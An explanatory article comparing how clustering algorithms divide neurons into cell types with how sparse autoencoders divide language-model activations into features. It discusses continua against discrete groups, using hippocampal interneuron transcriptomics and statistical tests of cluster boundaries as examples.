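# Continuous gradients and discrete units in brains and language models

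## Cell types, model features and how algorithms divide them

Neuroscientists have sorted neurons into types since the late nineteenth century, when Santiago Ramón y Cajal described and drew their shapes. Much of the sorting now relies on measuring how strongly each cell expresses each gene, then using an algorithm to group cells with similar measurements. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, do something comparable with large language models. They record the numbers inside a model while it processes text, and an algorithm breaks those numbers down into components, each ideally representing one recognisable property of the text. One atlas of the mouse brain lists 5,322 groups of cells at its finest level, and a single list of components for a language model can exceed a hundred thousand.

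The algorithms used to identify cell types and model features return a list of units for any input, whether it is clustered or continuous, so the list may not show that the thing studied comes in units. In both brains and language models, researchers have found variation that looks continuous, with intermediate cases between the extremes. Some neurons grade into one another, and days of the week lie around a circle inside language models. Whether the lists misdescribe such cases depends a good deal on how the algorithms produce the lists.

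### Cells as points in gene space

Lists of cell types come mainly from single-cell RNA sequencing. As The Transmitter's *Welcome to the second single-cell revolution* describes it, the laboratory first breaks the tissue into single cells or nuclei, which destroys the record of their positions. It then captures each cell's messenger RNA (working copies of its active genes) and attaches a barcode that marks the cell of origin. It amplifies and sequences the molecules from thousands of cells in one reaction. Counting the molecules from each gene that carry a given barcode gives that cell's transcriptome.

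If a laboratory measures the expression of 20,000 genes, each cell is represented by a list of 20,000 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 20,000-dimensional space, where cells with similar gene expression lie close together. Analysts typically keep the genes that vary most from cell to cell, compress the remaining data into fewer dimensions and cluster the points there, as *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* describes.

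In k-means, the simplest clustering algorithm to describe, the analyst picks a number k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Cell atlases mostly rely on more elaborate methods, but nearly all clustering algorithms, according to *scClustViz*, have some setting that affects the number of clusters. The result also depends on other choices, such as which cells to discard and how many genes to keep. *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics* describes one group's experience of reanalysing public data. It was not unusual for the group to find 20% more or fewer clusters than the original publication, and between 50% and 70% of the cell-type assignments agreed. These figures are one laboratory's impression,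 not the result of a controlled survey, but the discrepancy is large for lists that readers tend to take as inventories.

A cluster is a group of cells that an algorithm returned. It is evidence, sometimes good and sometimes poor, for a cell type, which is a kind of cell that someone claims exists in biology. Published atlases often do not distinguish the two. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* sorts about four million mouse brain cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 "clusters or types". The subclasses, which many neuroscientists call families, are broad groups such as the Pvalb and Sst neurons, each named after a gene its members express.

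Clustering can also be hard or soft. Hard clustering gives each cell exactly one label. Soft clustering gives each cell a probability for every label, so a cell deep inside cluster A might get 0.98 for A, while a cell halfway to cluster B gets 0.5 for each. Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues (2019), in *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*, observed that most analyses of the time used hard definitions, and they expected soft ones to capture the diversity of neurons more flexibly. They are probably right, although soft clustering still begins from a list of labels. Its advantage is that it shows how well separated the groups are. Nearly every cell gets a probability close to 0 or 1 when the groups are well separated, whereas many intermediate probabilities mean that the boundary runs through a region with many cells.

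### Activations as points, and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small model common in interpretability work, the list has 512 numbers, so an activation is a point in a space with 512 axes, much as a cell is a point in gene space.

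The axes are a poor guide to meaning, because a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from a common explanation called superposition. In this account, a model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so training assigns them to overlapping directions, which does little harm as long as only a few of the properties occur at once.

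If that is correct, one should look for directions. Call a property of the input that a model represents in its activations a feature. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature is one direction, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

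where f(x) is the model's vector for the input x, each a is a direction, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the nonzero strengths might belong to tennis, to the two players and to decisive victories. The number of features M can far exceed the number of dimensions, and one can still work back from the vector to the strengths, provided that few of them are nonzero and the directions do not crowd together too much.

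*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on one wording of the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Circular representations of days and months are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is so hard to refute that they question whether it should be called a hypothesis.

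Their survey also includes a case in which the choice of feature determined whether a model's representation appeared linear. Nanda and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on records of the board game Othello and used linear probes, simple classifiers that use a direction in the activations, to read the state of the board. Probes for black against white pieces reached 62% to 75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% on the same model.

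A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding such directions without naming the features in advance. Anthropic's interpretability researchers drew attention to the method in 2023 with *Towards monosemanticity*, which decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. An SAE is a neural network with a single hidden layer. Write an activation as a row of numbers x. Apart from constant offsets, the SAE computes a code z and then a reconstruction:

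z = ReLU(xW), reconstruction = zD

W and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The code z usually has many more entries than x. D is the dictionary. Each of its rows is an atom, that is, a direction in the activation space, and the matching entry of z gives the atom's strength, which is zero on most inputs. Multiplying z by D adds up the atoms in proportion to their strengths. Training looks for the W and D that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

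‖x − zD‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Cunningham and colleagues used this loss. Later designs vary the penalty. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, penalise the number of nonzero strengths instead of their sum.

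A case with one atom shows where the zeros come from. Suppose an activation has length a and points along an atom of length 1. If the atom is used at strength z ≥ 0, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2 when a exceeds λ/2, and at z = 0 otherwise. So the penalty shrinks every strength a little and sets the weak ones to zero.

The penalty also favours merging atoms that occur together. If two atoms at right angles always occur together at strength 1, their combined penalty is 2λ. One atom pointing midway between them, at strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training will therefore tend towards the single atom, whether or not the model treats the two properties as distinct. Peng and colleagues accept a version of this point: if two features occurred on exactly the same inputs in the training data, nobody could separate them using those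 data.

Many of the resulting atoms are still easy to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds to apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the activation lowered the prediction of "s" as the next token more than any other prediction. But they also found two other apostrophe atoms, for contexts such as "I'll" and "don't". This raises the question of whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three. The same problem arises in deciding whether to split a family of neurons.

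Unlike a cluster label, an atom has a strength. A single atom at varying strength can therefore represent a quantity that grows along a straight direction, as the sentiment of film reviews appears to in some models, without dividing it into discrete units. This becomes difficult when the intermediate cases lie along a curve, because no single direction follows it.

### Good fits to data without groups

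The usual measure of fit is the share of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the data around their mean. The error is the difference between a point and its reconstruction, which is the centre of its cluster or, for an SAE, zD.

Now take points that lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12. Cut the line into k equal pieces and replace each point by the midpoint of its piece. Every piece is itself an even line, of length 1/k, so the variance left over inside it is 1/(12k²). Dividing by 1/12 leaves 1/k², and the variance explained is therefore

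1 − 1/k²

The data contain no groups, but dividing them into two groups explains 75% of the variance, five explain 96% and ten explain 99%. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the data form discrete groups.

Real gaps between groups barely change the share of variance explained. Suppose we squeeze the points in each of the five pieces towards its fixed midpoint, until the groups are half as wide as before and separated by gaps of the same width. The five clusters are now real, and they explain 99.0% of the variance, the same as dividing the unbroken line into ten arbitrary pieces.

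The error falls as k rises, so many analysts look for an "elbow" in the curve, the point at which further clusters stop helping much. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) tests several such rules on toy data, and all failed on evenly spread points. A classic alternative, the variance-ratio criterion, compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. It peaked at six clusters for points from a normal distribution, although the right answer was one.

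A sounder check is to compare the clustering score with the scores that data without groups would produce. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* applies this check to a claim that people with depression fall into distinct subtypes. Three clusters gave the best scores in the new patient sample. The researchers then drew artificial data from a single normal distribution, clustered them in the same way, and found that scores as high were not unusual (p = 0.45 on one index, p = 0.19 on the other). The original study had not run this comparison. For sequencing data, *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) builds a similar test into the clustering algorithm to address overconfidence in the discovery of new cell types. However, data spread evenly along a line do not follow a normal distribution either, so rejecting a single normal distribution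 does not show whether the data have gaps or just another smooth shape.

Another approach tests the clusters on cells that were not used to make them. *Single nucleus multi-omics identifies human cortical cell regulatory genome diversity* measured both RNA and DNA methylation, a chemical marking of the genome, in the same 3,898 neurons. The researchers clustered the cells by methylation at several resolutions and tested how closely each cluster's average RNA profile matched individual cells. For cells that had contributed to the averages, the error fell steadily as the number of clusters grew. For held-out cells, it fell and then rose again once further splitting only followed noise. This test guards against too many clusters, but it does not detect gaps between them. For cells spread evenly along a line, the best number of clusters by this test could still be well above one. It would also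 rise as the laboratory sampled more cells, because smaller clusters would still contain enough cells for a reliable average.

The fit of an SAE needs the same caution. He and colleagues compared SAEs with targets of 80 and 160 active atoms per activation. Variance explained hardly differed, but when the reconstruction replaced the real activation, the model generally performed better with 160. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering the true structure as a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity. It cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which an SAE that kept a fixed number of atoms per input recovered 98.4% of the features when that number was 20, but 23.4% when it was 50. The true features of a real language model aren't known, so a similar drop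 there would go unnoticed.

Finding the same features in different dictionaries is better evidence than a good fit. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the data meet certain conditions, then dictionaries of increasing size should recover the most common features first and keep them. They tested this by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in all five of the larger sizes. Between dictionaries from five different bodies of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that ranks directions by variance, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

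Arbitrary slices of a continuum probably wouldn't persist like this. When the evenly divided line goes from five pieces to ten, every old midpoint falls on a boundary. The result is therefore evidence for discrete features, at least for a large part of what these two models represent. It is less informative about the roughly 30% that did not persist, which could include a curve or two without noticeably changing the average.

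### Separate groups, continua and blur

A set of cells or activations might form separate groups, a continuum, separate groups with continuous variation inside them, or separate groups that measurement noise has blurred together. A clustering algorithm can return the same list of separate clusters in all four cases.

Separate groups do exist. Yuste and colleagues give the example of bipolar cells in the mouse retina, which come in 15 types. Three independent measurements (gene expression, optical recordings of activity and electron microscopy) yield essentially the same 15, which would be unlikely if the divisions were arbitrary.

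At the other extreme, *Extensive and spatially variable within-cell-type heterogeneity across the basolateral amygdala* reports marked graded variation among the excitatory neurons of the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, though atlases frequently divide the same tissue into discrete subnuclei. Graded gene expression need not mean that the cell types themselves form a continuum. Neurons change which genes they express with activity, hormones and injury, as The Transmitter points out, so some of the gradation may reflect the cells' state when the laboratory collected them.

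The cortex seems to combine discrete cell types with continuous variation. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* reports that classes and subclasses are distinct on every kind of measurement, but the boundaries among many of the finest clusters are ambiguous and change with the method. Chandelier cells, a kind of Pvalb neuron, are a clearly distinct exception. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* finds a similar pattern beyond the cortex, with most subclasses containing clusters that connect continuously with one another.

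Blur is the hardest case to rule out. Sequencing misses many of the RNA molecules in a cell, so two cells of the same kind give different counts. If noise spreads two equally large groups into normal distributions, each with standard deviation σ, the combined distribution has one peak and no visible gap unless their centres are more than 2σ apart. *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* uses a similar pair of overlapping distributions to argue that discreteness is a matter of degree. Better data can sometimes settle the question. *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus* lists the number of genes detected, the number of cells and the estimate of noise among the factors that make clusters split or merge. The researchers who studied the amygdala argued against blur because sequencing at the depth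 they used needs relatively few cells to resolve discrete subtypes, and because other techniques showed the same gradients in intact tissue.

In language models, the blur comes instead from other features that the text activates. Researchers can read each activation exactly, but it includes these features too, and they scatter the points much as noise would.

Whether neurons form discrete types or gradients affects what researchers can predict about a cell and how they should design experiments. If the types are discrete, a cell's label captures most of what there is to know about it, and two cells with the same label should be nearly interchangeable. Yuste and colleagues rely on this when they recommend using marker genes to build genetic tools that label and manipulate one type at a time, and when they hope to trace disease genes to the types in which they act. If neurons vary along a gradient,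 a cell's position carries information that its label leaves out. *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology* (Shainer, Kappel and colleagues, 2025) makes that case for the zebrafish optic tectum, a visual centre in which neurons of one transcriptomic type differ with their location. *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation* examines a single type of visual neuron in the fruit fly for differences in gene expression that follow its gradient of synapses. A tool that silences "one cluster" from such a gradient acts on an arbitrary stretch of it, so a laboratory that divided the gradient elsewhere could get a different result.

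Interventions on language models rest on a similar assumption. If a feature is a direction, then adding a multiple of that direction to an activation raises the feature's strength. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) derives its steering method this way. He et al. pushed Qwen3 models towards refusing requests by intervening on selected SAE features. If a property lies on a curve, however, the experimenter needs to move the activation along that curve. Adding a large multiple of one direction instead moves it off the curve, to a region that may be outside the model's normal range of activations.

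## Hippocampal neurons: clusters, a shared continuous variable and tests for real boundaries

The hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, is a good place to compare clusters with cell types that anatomists already knew. Most neurons in its CA1 area are pyramidal cells, which excite other neurons, and a smaller number are inhibitory neurons, which suppress activity. Before single-cell sequencing, anatomists and physiologists had proposed at least 23 classes of these inhibitory neurons, based on where their axons end, how they fire and which marker molecules they contain. Some form synapses on the body of a pyramidal cell, some on the near or far parts of its dendrites (the branches that receive input), and some mainly on other inhibitory neurons.

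In *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018) asked whether a list of discrete classes is enough to describe these cells. They bred mice whose inhibitory neurons carry a red fluorescent protein, dissected CA1 from six animals and isolated the red cells. Of the 5,940 cells that passed quality control, 3,663 expressed the genes that mark inhibitory neurons. On average, the sequencing detected about 3,600 RNA molecules from 1,700 genes in each cell.

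### Ten groups and 49 clusters

Their clustering algorithm fits a mixture model, which assumes that every cell belongs to one of K clusters and that each cluster has its own average count for certain genes. The probability of a cell with counts x is

Pr(x) = π₁Pr(x | cluster 1) + … + π_K Pr(x | cluster K)

where each π is the share of cells in that cluster. Within a cluster, the model treats the genes as independent, so Pr(x | cluster k) is a product with one factor for each gene. Each factor comes from a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary more than random sampling alone would make them. In the version used here, a gene with average μ has standard deviation √(μ + μ²/2). For an average of 1,000 molecules, this is about 708, so a cell with 500 molecules is unremarkable. Ten molecules of a gene that the cluster does not express, on the other hand, count heavily against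 membership.

The algorithm lets only 150 genes have different average expression levels in different clusters. It picks the genes that most improve the fit and gives every other gene a single average across all cells. This keeps noise in thousands of weakly expressed genes from obscuring the informative ones.

The algorithm starts with all the cells in one cluster. It splits each cluster in two, assigns every cell to the cluster that makes its counts most probable, recalculates the averages and repeats. It then deletes any cluster that improves the fit by less than a threshold set by the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). The BIC subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the data's probability under the model) for each extra parameter. With 150 genes and 3,663 cells, the penalty for one cluster is (150/2) × ln 3,663, or about 615. The algorithm keeps a cluster only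 if moving its cells to their next-best clusters would lower the log-likelihood by more than 615.

Harris and colleagues sorted the cells into 49 clusters in 10 major groups, which they call continents because the groups form separate islands on a two-dimensional map of the cells. They matched 41 clusters to known cell types by comparing marker genes with the older literature, and proposed the other eight as new types. Every previously described class appeared in the data.

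Three of those classes shared one cluster, which shortened the list of types. Different laboratories had described them separately, each after testing for only a few molecules. Harris and colleagues therefore stained hippocampal tissue from three other mice for several of the molecules at once. They focused on neurons that stained intensely for NOS1, an enzyme that marks this cluster. All 20 of the cells they tested for the peptides SST and NPY contained both, and 35 of 42 contained a third peptide, PENK, as expected from the cluster. Neither the algorithm nor a manual search found any subdivision in the group, which forms an island on the map. The group is a strong candidate for a discrete cell type.

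Harris and colleagues define an isolation metric to measure how distinct each cluster is. They take the log-likelihood lost when a cluster's cells move to their next-best clusters and divide it by the number of cells times ln 2. The result, in bits per cell, is the extra information needed to describe a cell's gene expression if its cluster did not exist.

The BIC threshold applies to the whole cluster, so the isolation per cell needed to pass it depends on cluster size. A loss of 615 equals about 888 bits, which means a cluster of 20 cells is kept only if its isolation exceeds 44 bits per cell, while a cluster of 400 needs just over 2. The small clusters on the list must therefore be very distinct, but a large one may barely differ from its neighbour. The threshold can also hide rare types. The map showed a few cells with features of two known types, basket cells and axo-axonic cells, but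 too few to form a cluster.

### More cells, more clusters

Harris and colleagues reran the clustering on random subsets of their cells, and the number of clusters rose linearly with the number of cells. They also simulated shallower sequencing by randomly discarding molecules from each cell. The number of clusters rose almost linearly with depth, with a slight flattening that was not statistically significant. The same analyses of 761 inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex gave similar results, and the number of clusters was not close to a maximum in either dataset.

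The BIC explains part of this. The gain from splitting a cluster grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the total number of cells. Suppose a split improves the log-likelihood by 3 per cell. In a cluster of 100 cells, the gain is 300, which is less than the penalty of 615, so the algorithm doesn't make the split. If the laboratory sequences four times as many cells, the gain becomes 1,200 and the penalty only about 720, so the algorithm makes the split even though the cells differ no more than before.

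However, a single smooth gradient would not produce a straight line. Once a gradient is divided into short pieces, the gain per cell from splitting a piece again shrinks with the square of that piece's length, so the number of clusters that the BIC supports grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cells. Eight times as many cells would give about twice as many clusters. The faster growth in CA1 suggests that the cells vary along several dimensions at once, that more rare types cross the threshold as cells are added, or both.

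Some of the extra clusters seem to be real cell types. In the visual cortex data, the original analysis found 23 clusters and the new algorithm found 30. One of the additional clusters had the gene expression of single-bouquet cells, which another laboratory had identified by shape and then sequenced. The original analysis had grouped these cells with neurogliaform cells, but the genes that distinguish the two types appeared in almost entirely separate sets of cells.

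Harris and colleagues conclude that there is no clearly defined answer to how many cell classes a circuit contains. They also warn that finding more clusters in CA1 than in the visual cortex does not show that CA1 is more complex, because the CA1 sample was larger and the algorithm more sensitive. The ten continents are much better supported than the 49 clusters.

### Clusters that divide a continuum

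The independence assumption explains how several clusters can divide one continuum. Along a gradient, many genes rise and fall together, but a single cluster in this model cannot reproduce that correlation. Several clusters with slightly different averages can approximate it, so the algorithm places them side by side along the gradient even if there is no gap between them.

To find out which boundaries coincide with gaps, Harris and colleagues compared clusters in pairs. For each cell, they calculated how much more probable its counts were under one cluster's averages than under the other's, using all the genes instead of the chosen 150. They estimated the averages from some cells and scored others, because scoring the same cells would make even a random division look real. If two clusters are discrete, the scores should form two humps, with few cells in between. The researchers summarised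 the separation as

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each cluster.

The distribution for basket cells and axo-axonic cells had two clear peaks, with a d′ of 7.2. The distribution for ivy cells and a group of neurogliaform cells had a single peak, with a d′ of 1.5, so these types grade into each other continuously, even though cells at the two ends of the range differ in gene expression and in where their axons go. Two neighbouring clusters of cells that express the gene *Cck* overlapped considerably, with a d′ of 3.1 and a slight sign of two peaks.

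The middle value, a d′ of 3.1, can arise without a gap between the two groups. If points are spread evenly along a line one unit long, with no noise, and the line is cut in half, the two means are half a unit apart and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.144, which gives a d′ of about 3.5. A d′ of 7.2 is far more than an evenly filled line could give. A low value is also ambiguous, because noise could blur two separate types into a single hump with a d′ of 1.5.

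Even a clear gap in gene expression may not match the division anatomists make by cell shape. *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus* reports both gene expression and shape for 67 CA1 neurons of the Pvalb family. Harris and colleagues had divided this family into two main groups and assigned axo-axonic cells to one of them. But cells with axo-axonic shapes and cells with basket shapes both mapped onto both groups. A classifier trained on gene expression could tell basket cells from the others only 61% of the time. The sample included just seven axo-axonic cells, so it is weak evidence about that type. The gap that Harris and colleagues found remains, but these results cast doubt on the names they gave to the cells on either side.

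### One variable for many cell types

Harris and colleagues also tried summarising each cell with a single number instead of a cluster label, using latent factor analysis. "Latent" means that nobody measures the number directly and the algorithm infers it from the gene counts. In their model, the average count of gene g in cell c is

μ = 2 exp(w_g f_c + b_g)

Here f_c is the cell's number, or factor value, b_g sets the gene's baseline, and w_g is the gene's weight on the factor. The gene's expression rises with f if the weight is positive and falls if it is negative. To fit the model, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the cells' values fixed and finds the weights and baselines that make the observed counts most probable, then holds those fixed and finds the best value for each cell. It doesn't use the cluster labels, and each gene has the same weight in every cell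 type.

This method returns a continuous variable for any data, much as clustering returns clusters. Even entirely discrete types would have different factor values. The test of a shared continuous variable is whether the values also vary within a group, and whether expression of the same genes changes with them in different groups.

They do vary within groups, and the ranges for different types overlap. To test the second point, the researchers calculated how strongly each gene correlated with the factor inside each of the ten continents. These correlations agreed well between the continent of Pvalb basket cells and related types and one of the Cck continents (a rank correlation of 0.58 across genes), and all the other pairs agreed more than chance would predict. Some agreement is inevitable, though, because the algorithm calculates every cell's value from the same genes with the same weights.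 The researchers also found a similar pattern in a separate dataset of Pvalb cells from the cortex, which is therefore more persuasive evidence.

The factor also plausibly reflects which cells a neuron targets and where on them it connects. Its average value is highest in clusters identified with cells that target the bodies of pyramidal cells or the start of their axons. It is lower in types that target dendrites close to the cell body, and lower still in those that target distant dendrites, such as neurogliaform cells. Cells that target other inhibitory neurons have the lowest values. Within one Cck continent, values also fall smoothly from cells with the markers of body-targeting neurons to cells with the markers of dendrite-targeting ones.

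The genes with positive weights fit this order. Five genes associated with fast spiking, four for ion channels and one for a synaptic protein, rank in about the top 5% for their correlation with the variable. Other positively weighted genes contribute to energy metabolism and the production and release of GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. Many genes for neuropeptides, which act more slowly, have negative weights. Harris and colleagues therefore interpret the variable as a range from fast-spiking, metabolically active cells that target cell bodies to slower cells that target distant dendrites or other inhibitory neurons. However, they inferred the axon targets from marker genes and did not observe them in the sequenced cells.

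The factor might instead reflect a neuron's recent activity, since some of the genes most strongly correlated with the factor, including *Pvalb*, change their expression when a neuron fires more or less. If so, a cell's position on the continuum would be temporary and might change from week to week.

Harris and colleagues tested this with another laboratory's data from mice kept in the dark and then exposed to light for several hours. For each gene, they compared the change in expression in the visual cortex with the gene's weight on the factor. The correlation was 0.26 in Sst cells, 0.11 in Pvalb cells and not significant in Vip cells. The first two correspond to about 7% and 1% of the variation in gene weights. Activity probably accounts for some of the continuum, at least in Sst cells, but this test gives little reason to think that activity accounts for most of it. The link with axon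 targets also suggests a more permanent cause, because adult neurons are unlikely to reroute their axons extensively. However, a few hours of light in the visual cortex is a limited substitute for the lifelong activity of hippocampal neurons.

### Continuous position and activity in living mice

Correlations among genes show that cells regulate those genes together, but not that a cell's position on the resulting continuum matters for anything else. Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022), a group that also included Harris, later tested whether it does in the visual cortex of living mice. In *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, they recorded neurons and then identified their types.

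The researchers used a microscope to measure calcium signals, which indicate firing, in the upper layers of the cortex while the mice were free to run on a floating ball. They then removed the brain, cut the imaged region into slices 15 micrometres thick and located the RNA of 72 chosen genes in the slices. They aligned the slices with the earlier images to find the same cells. From 17 sessions in four mice, they obtained 1,090 different inhibitory neurons and assigned them to 5 subclasses, 11 types and 35 subtypes from an existing atlas.

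Responses to visual stimuli differed significantly only between the broad subclasses. Bugeon and colleagues also measured each cell's state modulation, the difference between its activity while the mouse ran and its activity while the mouse stood still and the excitatory neurons fired in a slow common rhythm. State modulation varied between subclasses, between types within a subclass and between subtypes within a type. Yet a cell's position on a single axis predicted much of this variation. That axis was the first principal component of gene expression, the direction along which the cells vary most.

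Two neighbouring subtypes of putative neurogliaform cells provided the most direct comparison between labels and positions. One tended to fire more during running and the other more during the slow rhythm, but a gene expression atlas suggested that the boundary between them was somewhat arbitrary. The researchers measured each cell's position between the subtypes by the ratio of its probabilities of belonging to each. State modulation changed smoothly with position (r = −0.39), and position still predicted it after controlling for the subtype label (p = 0.03). Expression of two genes, *Ndnf* and *Cck*, also predicted state modulation after the same control.

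One would expect this if a label discards useful information about a cell on a gradient. But two sharply distinct subtypes could produce a similar result if the assignments were uncertain. A cell assigned to a subtype with probability 0.6 is more likely to be misassigned than one with probability 0.99, so the probability would help predict activity even without a real continuum. Bugeon and colleagues report that most cells had a high probability for one subtype, which makes this less of a concern. Either way, the association is moderate, since a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variance.

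The study also doesn't settle whether gene expression shapes activity or activity shapes gene expression. The subtypes differ in anatomy too, which is one reason to doubt that activity is the whole cause. Those that fired more at rest have narrower spikes and a smaller share of their axons in the outermost layer of the cortex, according to separate recordings from brain slices. They also express more of the receptors through which acetylcholine, a transmitter linked to arousal, inhibits a cell. This suggests how gene expression could influence activity.

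The cortical component and the hippocampal factor are probably different variables, although both have fast or narrow spikes at one end. Harris and colleagues gave high factor values to both Pvalb and Cck basket cells. According to *Integrating endocannabinoid signaling, CCK interneurons, and hippocampal circuit dynamics in behaving animals*, the activity of these two types is inversely related, and the same contrast holds in the visual cortex between Pvalb cells and the relatives of Cck basket cells. The hippocampal factor therefore seems a poor guide to how activity changes with brain state across families, though it may still be useful within one.

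### Gradients among pyramidal cells

Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus vary continuously too, along its length from the dorsal to the ventral end. *Hipposeq* (Cembrowski, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes large differences in gene expression along this axis within several classes of excitatory neuron. The pyramidal cells of CA1 and two kinds of cell in the neighbouring dentate gyrus change along the axis without clear subdomains, but the pyramidal cells of CA3 form discrete subpopulations.

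Comparing only the two ends cannot distinguish a gradient from a sharp boundary between them. Harris and colleagues provide some evidence about the cells in between, because their sorting also let through 357 excitatory neurons. In the main group, expression of the genes that differ between dorsal and ventral CA1 varied continuously. Only 62 cells fell into separate small clusters, and these seemed to come from the edge of CA1 or from the adjacent subiculum.

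The subiculum is organised differently from CA1, although the two regions adjoin and both contain pyramidal cells. *The subiculum is a patchwork of discrete subregions* reports that clusters of the subiculum's pyramidal cells correspond to distinct zones. For example, one marker gene labels the deepest layer, while another labels the part furthest from CA1. This difference between the regions makes it less likely that sequencing simply finds gradients in every population of similar neurons.

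### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

After clustering cells, researchers often test statistically whether two clusters differ in gene expression. If they use the same cells for both steps, the test is almost guaranteed to find a difference, because the clustering has already separated cells whose expression differs.

For example, if we draw 60 numbers from one normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and split them at the median, the means of the two halves will be about 1.6 apart, and the standard deviation within each half will be about 0.6. An ordinary t-test then gives a t of about 10 and a p-value below 10⁻¹², even though there was only one group. Sampling more cells makes the same difference in means even more "significant".

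The ordinary test mistakenly compares the difference between two clusters with the difference expected between groups chosen in advance. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) instead compares it with the differences that would arise in data without separate groups when the algorithm returns the same two clusters. In the paper's simulations of a single group, the ordinary test wrongly found a difference in 85% to 100% of cases. In one set of 900 tests on such data at the 5% level, the paper's method did so in 5.7%.

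Their test starts by assuming that all the cells in the two clusters share one mean and follow a normal distribution. It keeps the cells' observed covariance, which describes how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Under this assumption, every arrangement of the cells with that mean and covariance is equally likely. A computer generates thousands of these arrangements, reclusters each one and keeps those that return the original two clusters. The p-value is the share of the kept arrangements in which the clusters are at least as far apart as in the real data.

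Chen and Gao applied the test to mouse neurons from an earlier study, including 60 cells from a single subclass of CA1 pyramidal neurons called CA1Pyr2. A standard clustering algorithm divided these cells into groups of 20 and 40. The ordinary test gave p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference between the groups, while the new test gave p = 0.76. With 180 cells of the same subclass, the algorithm returned three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻²⁰ for all three pairs, while the new test found no significant difference between any pair, with all reported p-values at least 0.29. The new test could still detect large differences. In a mixture of inhibitory neurons, CA1 pyramidal cells and oligodendrocytes (cells that insulate axons), it separated all three types, with p-values of 0.003 or less.

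These results show that an extremely small p-value from the ordinary test is not evidence of subtypes. They do not show that CA1Pyr2 cells form a continuum or are all alike, because a test can fail to reject when it lacks the power to detect a real difference. For example, when Chen and Gao ran a faster version of their test on the mixture of three cell types, it gave p = 0.97 for the comparison between inhibitory neurons and pyramidal cells, which are undoubtedly different.

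The test's assumptions also limit what it can show about a gradient. If cells lie along a gradient with most of them near the middle, their distribution may be close to a single normal distribution stretched in one direction. The test allows any covariance, so it will treat such a gradient as one group. A rejection would not establish a gap, because cells spread evenly along a gradient are not normally distributed. RNA counts are not normally distributed either. Chen and Gao work with principal components and leave a version of the test for counts to future research.

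Harris and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, would divide the same gradient into more and more clusters as the number of cells grew. Their d′ analysis only partly avoids using data twice. It estimates the averages from one set of cells and scores another, but the scored cells' cluster labels appear to come from the original clustering, which used all the cells. This hardly matters for a d′ of 7.2, but for a boundary with a d′ near 3, more convincing evidence would have to come from measurements the clustering did not use, such as the cells' shapes or how cells of one type are spaced across the tissue.

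## Motor cortex neurons: genes, shape and electrical behaviour measured in the same cell

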